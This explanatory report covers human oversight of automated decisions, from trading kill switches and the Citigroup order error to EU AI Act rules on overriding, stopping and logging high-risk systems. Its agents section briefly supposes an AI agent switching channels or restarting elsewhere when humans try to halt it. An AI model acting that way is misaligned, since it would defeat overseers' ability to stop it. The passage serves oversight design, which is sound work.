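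RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. If the firm documents both steps, an investigator can tell a considered exception from a trader forcing an order through. The record should also give the reason, as with any override.

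Two further records help reconstruct the system's behaviour. The firm must be able to determine who made each material software change, who approved it, when, and what changed. Firms that use high-frequency techniques, which involve sending many orders at great speed, must also record the details of each order immediately after submission and keep them for five years. These details include the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, and the time format goes down to a millionth of a second.

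With both records, an investigator can put the orders in sequence and work out which version of the software should have produced them, though a different version may have been running. At Knight, a record that staff had approved and installed the new code would have been misleading unless it listed each server separately.

### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker, Citigroup Global Markets, meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, describes that morning's events in its *Final Notice* (2024).

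A failed data feed hid the mistake. The order-entry system was supposed to multiply the number of units by the index price, but without the feed it used a default of minus one. It therefore displayed minus 58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader checked only this one.

At 8.56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK regulator responsible for the safety and soundness of large financial firms, reports that 65 of the warnings concerned *hard blocks*, which an individual trader cannot override. The rest concerned *soft blocks*, which a trader can dismiss. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list.

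The basket triggered a soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million, but according to its message, the system could not find the value because market data was missing. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
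| Hard blocks stopped these orders | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected these because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| The algorithm received the rest | 284 | $189bn |
| Automatic controls suspended these after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| These remained available to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The algorithm spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order at 9.10. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total.

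The hard blocks worked as designed, but they applied to each stock separately and allowed orders of up to $2 billion per stock, while the trader had intended to sell an average of about $170,000 of each. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. That block would have cancelled the whole order, and the trader could not have overridden it. Citigroup added it in London 11 days after the error.

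Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 5%, the control would have suspended more orders. An emergency setting can easily become permanent, so a record of a changed threshold is more useful if it includes a date for reviewing the change.

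Monitoring did not make up for these weaknesses. Within seconds of the order, the system generated 284 alerts about unusually large trades. The team that normally watched for them was on leave. The covering team was calling other desks and checking news services to find out why the market had fallen, and did not escalate the alerts. A second team's monitoring system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 9.31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

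The trader had discovered the mistake at 9.07 from a different screen, which showed a large and growing negative position when it should have been positive. Cancelling the order then took several attempts. The records show the alerts and clicks in detail, but not how much the trader had read. A later section covers experiments on reviewers' attention, which address that question more directly.

### When exchanges cancel trades

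A kill function cannot undo a trade. To reverse one, the firm needs the other party's agreement or a ruling from the exchange, which may cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous". In US share markets, the exchange compares the price of the trade with a reference price, usually the last one before the problem began, and cancels the trade if the difference is large enough. A trade that nobody intended will therefore normally stand if it took place near the market price.

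After the flash crash, exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, FOW reported. They cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those at 2.40 that afternoon. Many other trades at very low prices stood, including any at a 59% discount. Exchanges had picked the cut-off after the event, so traders could not have known it when they decided whether to buy. The SEC approved clearer thresholds in September 2010, including 30% for events affecting 20 or more stocks. After Knight's error, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

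Exchanges let most trades stand to protect the people on the other side. Someone who bought from Citigroup that morning did not know about the typing error and may have resold the shares within seconds. Cancelling the first trade would then leave that person owing shares they no longer had. The risk of cancellation can also discourage firms from buying in a crash, when buyers are most needed. Leaving the loss with the firm that made the mistake gives it a reason to improve its controls, although some traders gain or lose by chance.

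European exchanges can also cancel trades in exceptional cases. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, trading venues must publish and keep full records of their policies on preventing disorderly trading, including their measures to minimise erroneous trades. An investigator can therefore check whether an exchange followed the policy in force at the time.

### What supervisors expect in 2025 and 2026

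The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not documented who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff poorly understood how the controls worked. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) confirms that the regulator required formal attestations from two of the firms to make sure they improved.

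ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, coordinated a review of pre-trade controls in 2024 after a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022. The findings led to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). The briefing is not binding, but it explains how ESMA thinks national supervisors should apply RTS 6.

ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. Not even a whole trading desk should be able to override a hard block outside the exceptions procedure, and traders must not be able to avoid one by splitting an order. ESMA recommends that soft blocks take some effort to dismiss, such as retyping the order details. This would have made Citigroup's mistake harder to repeat, because the trader would have had to enter the quantity again. Hard blocks are still important because retyping can also become routine.

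The briefing also covers the fault that caused Knight's losses. It recommends that firms check both the parent order and the child orders, and compare the cumulative total of the child orders with the parent in case the algorithm gets into a loop. It also recommends that firms count how often each control is triggered and use the counts when they revise the limits.

ESMA considers a firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading if an algorithm determines any of an order's parameters, such as its price or timing, for purposes beyond simple routing. It rejects some firms' argument that they are exempt because a trader approves each order. These firms must still have automatic limits, whereas under Article 22 of the GDPR, genuine human review can take a decision outside the rule.

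Neither RTS 6 nor its parent directive mentions AI, but ESMA expects firms to cover AI in their annual self-assessments and be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. It advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, or change an alert trigger or the kill-switch logic. Small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms should consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set limits, even if conventional software sends the orders. AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so the Act's stop requirement, described in the next section, does not apply on that basis.

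### Which lessons apply to decisions about people

Our bank could adopt several of these controls. It could limit automated refusals per hour and pause the system at that limit until a named person restarted it. When the salary feed failed on Monday, a well-chosen limit would have stopped most of the wrong refusals before anyone knew the cause. The bank could also instruct staff to suspend refusals before investigating, and send alerts to someone whose job includes responding to them. ESMA expects trading firms that outsource their algorithms to be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent, and a bank that buys a scoring system needs the same power.

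The bank would have to measure different things, however. Trading limits are largely designed around the firm's own financial exposure. Refusing a loan reduces that exposure, so a bank could wrongly refuse thousands of people without approaching a credit limit. It would need to watch refusal rates, missing data and successful complaints, preferably broken down by branch or type of applicant, because an overall average can hide a fault affecting a small group.

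Even good limits would miss many individual errors, because one unfair refusal among hundreds of ordinary ones will not trigger an alarm. Citigroup's trader could see within minutes that the firm had the wrong position, but a bank does not normally find out whether an applicant it refused a loan would have repaid. The applicant still needs a person who can examine the case and change the result.

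A benefits system can also be harder to stop safely than a trading system, because people may depend on it for their next payment. An agency that discovers a fault in its debt calculations should be able to suspend new debts while continuing to pay benefits. This requires separate controls for the two functions and enough staff to handle urgent cases.

The case for letting mistaken trades stand mostly does not apply to decisions about people. When a bank reverses a refusal, there is usually no innocent third party who relied on it. But some decisions create a similar conflict. An employer may have already hired someone else when it discovers that its software wrongly rejected an applicant.

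## The EU AI Act's powers to monitor, override and stop

The EU AI Act covers many more kinds of decision than the trading rules, and it is much less precise. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It sets no time limits, whereas RTS 6 requires an alert within five seconds.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text that includes the July 2026 amendments, lists five things that a system must enable its overseers to do. They must be able to understand and monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can justify simpler measures for a less risky system.

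A provider can build a measure into the system, such as a button that holds all refusals, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a daily comparison of refusal rates by branch. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's duties, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In our example, the bank decides who may press the button that the software company designed.

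*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that deployers do not have to implement the measures that a provider specifies. That seems too pessimistic, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing" those measures, which implies that they must implement them. A bank that skipped the daily comparison would therefore probably break the rules. A breach would be much harder to show if the instructions merely recommended "appropriate supervision".

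### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The regulation also moved AI in machinery to separate rules. It softened the general duty to improve staff's understanding of AI, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the stricter requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems remain.

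Many older systems will stay outside the rules for longer. According to Cooley, a provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new obligations until the provider significantly changes the design. Our bank could therefore still be using a scoring system without the features Article 14 requires in 2028, although Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to its decisions. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

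### What each power requires

To *understand and monitor* a system, a loan officer needs to know its limits, such as which types of applicant the developers had little data on. The officer also needs to see many cases at once because, under Article 14, monitoring includes detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The provider knows how the system performed in testing, but the interface should let the bank set its own expected ranges because the bank knows what is normal locally. For instance, a branch near a university may always have many applicants with low incomes.

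The Act requires only that people can "remain aware" of automation bias. A warning in a training course might satisfy that wording without changing anyone's behaviour. A more useful interface would ask officers to record their own view in a sample of cases before it displayed the score. The bank could then measure how often the score changed their minds. It would also have to give officers time to form a view.

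To *interpret the output*, a person needs to know what a number measures. If a hiring tool gives an applicant 80 out of 100, the score may mean that she outscored 80% of the other applicants, or that her CV closely resembles the job description. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that convert the CV and the job description into lists of numbers and rank applicants by the similarity between them. A high score from such a tool does not mean that the applicant would be good at the job. The paper also warns that a provider that builds on another company's general-purpose model may lack the information to explain the output. A later section covers explanations.

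The power to *disregard, override or reverse* an output requires several functions. An officer might disregard a score and decide from the file because the system mishandled the applicant's foreign income records. An override only requires an interface that lets the officer replace the output. The kind of reversal described earlier also requires the system to have kept the previous state and a list of where the output went. Article 14 also lets people decide not to use the system in a particular situation.

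The bank must also give officers real authority to use these functions. If an officer can confirm a refusal alone but needs two managers' approval to overturn one, the bank has made it much easier to agree with the system than to disagree.

An overseer needs a "stop" button or a similar procedure to *interrupt* the system. A good interface would let the overseer choose what to stop, confirm that it has stopped and list the pending cases. The bank should name people who can stop the system whenever it is running, and tell them when they can act without asking a manager.

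### Two people must confirm a biometric match

Remote biometric identification systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. Their involvement is constitutive in Baum and Laux's terms, because the deployer cannot act on the match without their confirmation.

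The word "separately" matters because two reviewers catch more errors when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer saw the first one's answer and always agreed, the rate would still be one in ten. The actual rate is probably somewhere in between even when reviewers work alone, because the same blurred image can mislead both.

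The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is a large exception because those fields include some of the most likely users of the technology.

Article 26 adds a different safeguard when police use such a system to search recorded material for a particular suspect. They generally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop the search immediately and delete the linked personal data. The rule is unusually complete because it specifies who can end the use, when it must end and what the police must undo.

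### How to detect drift

A system can become less reliable even if nobody changes it, because the people or data it deals with change. Engineers call this *drift*. The Act does not prescribe a way to measure it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into practical checks, including whether an organisation monitors changes in the distribution of its data.

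A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share of cases in each score band with the share that the organisation expected, usually based on the data with which it developed or tested the model:

PSI = the sum over all bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. A band contributes zero if its share has not changed, and a positive amount if its share has grown or shrunk, because the two factors in the product then have the same sign.

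Suppose a benefits agency scores claims by how likely they are to contain an error. It pays low- and medium-risk claims automatically, but holds payment on high-risk claims until staff have checked them.

| Risk band | Expected share | Actual share | Actual − expected | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
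| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.063 |

Many organisations conventionally treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, so 0.063 would not trigger an alert. But the high band has grown by half, and 300 of every 1,000 claimants now have to wait for their money instead of 200. If the low band kept losing exactly what the high band gained, the PSI would not reach 0.1 until the high band held nearly 33% of claims.

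The usual threshold is based on how far the distribution has moved, not how much the movement harms people. The agency should therefore set a separate limit on the share of payments it holds, based on how long staff take to check a claim and how long claimants can manage without the money.

A national index can also mask a serious local fault. If an office with 5% of the claims has a broken data feed that puts all of them in the high band, the national shares become 47.5%, 28.5% and 24%. The PSI is only about 0.009, although every claimant at that office has to wait. Calculating the index for each office would expose the fault, but it would also cause false alarms at offices with few claims. With three bands and 20 claims, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.1. The alert level for a small office therefore has to depend on its number of claims.

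The index also can't distinguish a broken feed from a real change, such as a recession that brings in more complicated claims. It could stay at zero even if the system put the wrong people in each band, as long as each band's share stayed the same. To detect that error, staff need to check a random sample of claims from every band.

### Who must suspend, correct and report

If monitoring reveals a problem, the Act gives the deployer and the provider different duties. The provider's duties are in Articles 20 and 73.

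| What happens | Who must act | What they must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployer has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed | Deployer | Suspend use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor | Without undue delay |
| A deployer identifies a serious incident | Deployer | Inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
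| A provider has reason to think that its system breaches the Act | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers | Immediately |
| A serious incident occurs | Provider | Report it to the authority | Within 15 days of awareness, 10 after a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that discriminates may qualify even if nobody is physically harmed. A provider can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

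Article 72 also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. Perez notes that this monitoring uses data that deployers "may" supply, so a provider might not hear about problems that fall short of an incident. As a financial firm, our bank can meet its own monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Knight's engineers changed seven servers while still looking for the fault. A provider can limit the harm without destroying evidence by halting its system and preserving a copy.

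The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system for authorities and a way to hold providers accountable. The Commission issued the draft on 26 September 2025, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, nearly two months after the Act's deadline for the guidance. A 15-day reporting limit may work for spotting a pattern across many deployers, but it is too slow to protect people from a system that is making harmful decisions now, so their protection depends on the deployer suspending the system.

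Perez doubts that deployers can do this reliably. They monitor a system using the provider's instructions and may have no independent way to find risks that the provider missed. The Act also does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped. Market surveillance authorities can order a provider to correct or recall a system, and a recall can include disabling it. The provider may have up to 15 working days to comply, and the authorities have no power to use the stop function themselves.

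Perez suggests that when a deployer presents credible evidence, the authority should have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. This would help a bank that suspects a fault but cannot inspect the model. Article 26 already lets the bank suspend its own use, but other banks may continue to use the same system.

### What a safe state means for benefits and hiring

The Act does not define a "safe state". For a machine, it may mean that the moving parts have stopped, but for a system that makes decisions about people, it has to include what happens to those people while the system is stopped.

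If the benefits agency stops its system completely, a new claimant with no income gets nothing. Suppose the system normally decides 1,000 claims a day and staff can decide 200. After five days, 4,000 people are waiting, and staff would need another 20 working days to clear them even if no new claims arrived. The agency might instead make provisional payments, or have staff deal first with people who have no other income. If it makes provisional payments, it may later ask people to repay money they have spent, so it should decide in advance who will bear that cost.

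Stopping a hiring tool partway through can lead to unequal treatment of applicants. Suppose an employer stops its ranking tool after it has processed half of the applications, and recruiters read the rest. Two equally good applicants may then get different results because one applied earlier. It would be safer for the employer to hold all unsent rejections, extend the closing date and assess everyone by the same method. But applicants would wait longer, and some may need to answer another job offer before hearing back. If the employer has too few recruiters, they may read the first 50 CVs and ignore the others, which could be worse than using the faulty tool.

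The provider cannot define a safe state alone because it doesn't know how many staff each deployer has. It can build a function that holds pending decisions and passes them to people. Buscemi and colleagues check for this transfer, but a system could pass even if the people receiving the cases could not handle them. The deployer has to plan for this workload, preferably by rehearsing a halt.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to maintain a minimum service, set by sector rules, when an AI system stops. He finds no such duty in existing continuity law or in the AI rules he surveyed. The same duty would suit benefits, where the minimum might be a payment that covers food and rent. He also points out that the Act does not say who may restart a system or what evidence they need. A deployer should settle both questions before a halt, because pressure to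 restart will grow with the backlog.

### AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal by planning and taking a series of actions, such as sending emails or changing records, with little supervision. Article 14 applies to an agent only if its intended use is high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would qualify, but many agents that help with office work would not.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the usual stop controls will work for agents. Someone must specify in advance which events should trigger an automatic kill switch, which is difficult if the agent will face new situations. Rolling back to an earlier state may be impossible if the agent has taken irreversible actions. They argue that Article 14 wrongly assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse it.

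Ordinary supervision can fail simply because a system acts too quickly. If a recruiter checks a hiring agent every ten minutes and the agent sends a message every two seconds, it can send 300 messages between checks.

Even a prompt stop may be incomplete. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent: the AI model, its connections to other tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If the provider stops the model, the hiring agent's program may still send rejections the model has already written. If the employer cuts off the agent's email access, the program may try another channel. If a cloud company shuts down the program's server, the program can restart elsewhere. Cutting the power may damage the logs and cannot recall emails applicants have already received.

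Whether an agent reaches a safe state therefore depends on where people intervene and in what order. For the hiring agent, the employer would probably do best to block outgoing messages and changes to records first, then stop the program, then compare the log with what applicants received. Perez found no law that sets out such a sequence or provides for halting an agent at several points at once.

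Under the Act, one company can also have the duty to stop a system while another has the ability to do so. A company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, generally becomes the provider, but the original firm may still run the underlying model. The original firm must cooperate with the new provider, though Perez notes that the Act links this cooperation to showing that the system complies, not to stopping it. The new provider should therefore ensure that its contract covers emergency stops.

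Perez also had two language models classify reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the legal authority to carry it out was usually missing, but for agents it was usually the technical means. The finding on agents is tentative because they accounted for only about a tenth of the incidents, and the two models' classifications of how autonomous a system was differed relatively often.

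One option is to move some of the oversight to before the agent acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this is compatible with Article 14. Article 14 places its obligations on providers, and the paper argues that they must design agents so that people can also oversee them in advance if stepping in afterwards is not effective enough.

This approach is more promising if the limits apply to actions rather than situations. An employer cannot predict every way a hiring agent might go wrong, but it can still let the agent book interviews and require approval before it sends rejections. The program that carries out the agent's actions should enforce this limit, because the agent might misread or ignore a written instruction. Recital 73 of the Act supports this by calling for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Perez adds that a stop control should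 verify who is using it, or an outsider could shut the system down.

Such limits reduce the benefit of using an agent. If every rejection needs approval, recruiters may face hundreds of requests a day and start to approve them without thinking. An employer could require approval only for actions that are hard to undo and cap the number of other actions the agent can take between checks.

### Is Article 14 too vague?

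Before any of the Act's duties applied, the economist Johannes Walter worried that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" (Andrews, *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*). In 2026, Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, still found that the Act offers "limited operational guidance". Article 14 does not specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene, how many errors they should catch or how many cases they can handle.

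One reply is that a flexible standard can demand more than a precise one. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system, not merely to be present. Baum and Laux think Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, but accept that it is hard to say how effective oversight must be when nobody has defined "safe enough".

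Buscemi and colleagues offer a more practical reply, a list of specific checks. Those for human oversight include whether an operator can take control at any time and whether the system keeps tamper-evident records. They class all seven human oversight checks as controls, which concern procedures and safeguards, rather than as tests of how a system behaves. An auditor could therefore confirm that a bank has an override function without finding out whether officers use it when the system is wrong.

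A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, may fill some of these gaps. The table of contents of the draft, which the German standards body DIN published as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate entries for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. It also lists reaction times, overload, tests for automation bias and the independence of people who review biometric matches. Another entry covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which will matter for agents.

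The standard is voluntary, but once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. Gardhouse and colleagues reported that the standards for high-risk systems were due by the fourth quarter of 2026. That date looks optimistic for this standard, because the drafters still have to deal with the comments. Providers of stand-alone systems have until December 2027 to comply, but they must make many design choices well before then.

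## What must be logged, and a worked audit trail

Unless someone records an override, an outsider can't later check that it happened. The EU AI Act treats recording as a separate duty from oversight. Article 12 requires providers to make high-risk AI systems capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty starts on the same dates as the oversight duty in Article 14.

### What Article 12 requires

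*Article 12*, as published online by the Future of Life Institute, lists three purposes for the logs. They must help people identify when a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or has been changed so much that its original assessment no longer holds. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and help the deployer monitor it in use.

For most systems the article does not list any fields, so the provider has to work out which events are relevant. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for compliance gaps in companies' answers to questionnaires. The software treats six fields as mandatory: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. It also reports a gap if the log does not show which version of the system was running. These requirements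 are a sensible minimum, but they are the researchers' interpretation of the law.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification. The log must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. An investigator can therefore find both people who confirmed a match and ask whether they worked separately. The article does not require the log to show each person's verdict or when they gave it, although these details would be better evidence of independence.

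*Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, presents these four fields as the minimum for every high-risk system. The law does not require all four for every such system, but a bank that followed the guide would have a record of who reviewed each case.

### Does the general duty cover overrides?

Outside the biometric rule, Article 12 does not mention overrides, reversals or stops, but its purposes suggest that a log should include them. If our bank's officers override 40 refusals in one morning, those overrides are some of the best available evidence that the scoring system has a fault, and a log that omitted them would be a poor tool for identifying risks.

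The wording supports the opposite reading, because it concerns the "functioning" of the system and events that the system records automatically, whereas an override is something a person does. Lawmakers also named only the people who verify biometric matches, so a court could infer that they left out other reviewers on purpose.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for the broader reading. It calls logs of inputs, outputs, times and model versions "conformance-insufficient" when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor handovers and oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes also logging transfers of authority, the points at which a person checked the work, and who owned the final decision. This is good design advice, but Article 12 does not clearly require it. The safer conclusion is that a provider should log that an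 override occurred, as a relevant event, but that the Act does not expressly require the log to include the reviewer's name or reason.

This gap matters when loan officers change a result in the bank's own lending software and not in the scoring system the bank bought. The scoring system's log then ends with a refusal, and an auditor who had only that log would think the bank had turned the applicant down. The Act's retention rules also cover only logs that the system generates automatically, so a reason that an officer types into a separate case file may fall outside them. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises Article 21, which requires a provider to give authorities, on request, its automatically generated logs and documents that show conformity. An authority that also wanted the bank's case notes would have to rely on other powers.

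Data protection law fills part of the gap. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a bank that says its officers genuinely review refusals needs evidence of the review, regardless of what Article 12 requires. A provider can also close the gap by listing the recording of overrides as an oversight measure in its instructions for use, which deployers must follow.

### Six months or longer

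Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both requirements apply unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the other documents that financial services law requires, so that law will probably matter more for our bank than the six-month minimum.

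*Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, limits the provider's duty to logs "under their control", and Article 26(6) has the same limit. If the software company runs the scoring system on its own servers, the bank may hold no logs. The bank should therefore have a contract that entitles it to a copy, preferably even during a dispute with the software company.

Six months is a short time to discover that a decision was wrong. A rejected loan applicant may not learn until a year later that the bank lent to people with similar finances. The ordinary limitation period for civil claims in Germany is three years, and Colorado's new law requires companies to keep records for three years. Many people who challenged Robodebt debts were arguing about income from several years earlier.

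The requirement that the period be appropriate to the purpose could lead to longer retention, but it is harder to enforce than the six-month minimum because it calls for judgement. Driouich and colleagues tested their software on nine AI systems, and it found every retention period that was too short and raised no false alarms, because it only had to compare a stated period with six months. A bank that deleted its logs after six months, knowing that complaints often arrive later, would struggle to defend that choice as appropriate to the purpose.

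### What the draft standards add

Two draft standards would make the duty more concrete. One is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems, which the European standards body CEN circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025). It covers log entries from normal operation (such as software errors and unusual inputs), automated monitoring (such as drift and signs of bias) and human oversight.

The draft is clearer than Article 12 about logging human actions. It gives a "user override event" as an example of an entry type and notes that a manually recorded override can become part of the log. It also requires organisations to log events that "controllers" cause or observe, and defines controllers to include authorised people who correct a system's behaviour. However, the organisation chooses the relevant events according to risk, so a provider could still omit overrides. It would have to justify its criteria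 in the technical documentation, where an auditor could challenge them.

The introduction to the draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what they need to log until a system is running. The bank in our example might not have thought to record the status of its salary feed before the feed failed. The technical documentation must also specify what the system does if logging fails, for example because the storage is full. For a high-stakes decision, holding the case would usually be safer than continuing without a record.

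The companion standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, applies this work to the AI Act. Its May 2026 draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from automatic logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Our bank's system could pass both checks during the salary failure, because it was the right version and the bank was using it as intended, to score loan applications. The definition covers the system's conformity, so logs that satisfy it may not show whether the bank treated an applicant properly.

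Two other parts of the draft would help the applicant. The draft counts an expected change that does not occur as an "event", so a log could record that nobody acknowledged an alert. Where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must also arrange for the logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a person who lost a flat because of a wrong refusal, that could take much longer than six months.

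In June, Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 had just gone out for comment. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one links it to the Act and so creates the presumption of conformity. By 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updates.

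The catalogue entries give publication dates of 14 June 2027 for draft ISO/IEC 24970 and 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1, which would leave providers of stand-alone systems about six months to adapt. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes a faster route, in which a draft that passes the comment stage normally goes straight to publication unless the committee makes technical changes. A draft that leaves this much to judgement may well need such changes.

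Companies and applicants outside the committees have little influence over these choices. In November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What the UK regulator asks organisations to record

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks for the records that Article 12 leaves out. In *Human review*, part of its AI audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. It also expects them to log reviewers' other decisions, including what they did to challenge the system and what they considered before reaching a conclusion.

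The last item matters most when a reviewer agrees with the system, because a log of overrides doesn't record her work. A short note of what she considered would distinguish her from a colleague who approved the same refusal without reading the file. A note that any officer could paste in, such as "file reviewed, no concerns", is weak evidence, so the bank should ask for a detail that only someone who had opened the file would know.

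The toolkit also treats reviewers as a possible source of error. If developers use reviewers' decisions to improve the system, one careless or biased reviewer can make it worse for everyone. The ICO therefore wants organisations to be able to re-examine or overturn the decisions of a "rogue" reviewer, which requires each record to identify the reviewer.

The toolkit offers ways to meet the ICO's expectations but is not law. It applies to organisations in any sector that use AI to process personal data, while the AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. A UK bank that followed the toolkit would have better evidence about its reviewers than an EU bank that did only what Article 12 expressly requires.

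### A full trail for one refused loan

In our example, the woman with the steady job applied on Monday and the bank reversed its refusal on Thursday. Suppose the bank sends most refusals automatically but holds a random sample for an officer to check first. Her refusal was not in the sample. On Wednesday, an officer checked a second applicant's refusal, noticed that the salary was wrong and overrode the refusal, which led the bank to the fault. The first applicant's audit trail therefore has to include events from the second applicant's case.

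| Time | What the bank records | Later question it answers | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:14 | *Model version.* Model 4.2, with the lending rules in force that day | Which software and rules produced the refusal? | The bank cannot rerun the case as it stood on Monday |
| Mon 09:14 | *Input reference.* A pointer to a stored copy of the data, with salary zero and the note "no answer from salary feed" | Was the salary right, and where did it come from? | A broken feed looks the same as an applicant with no income |
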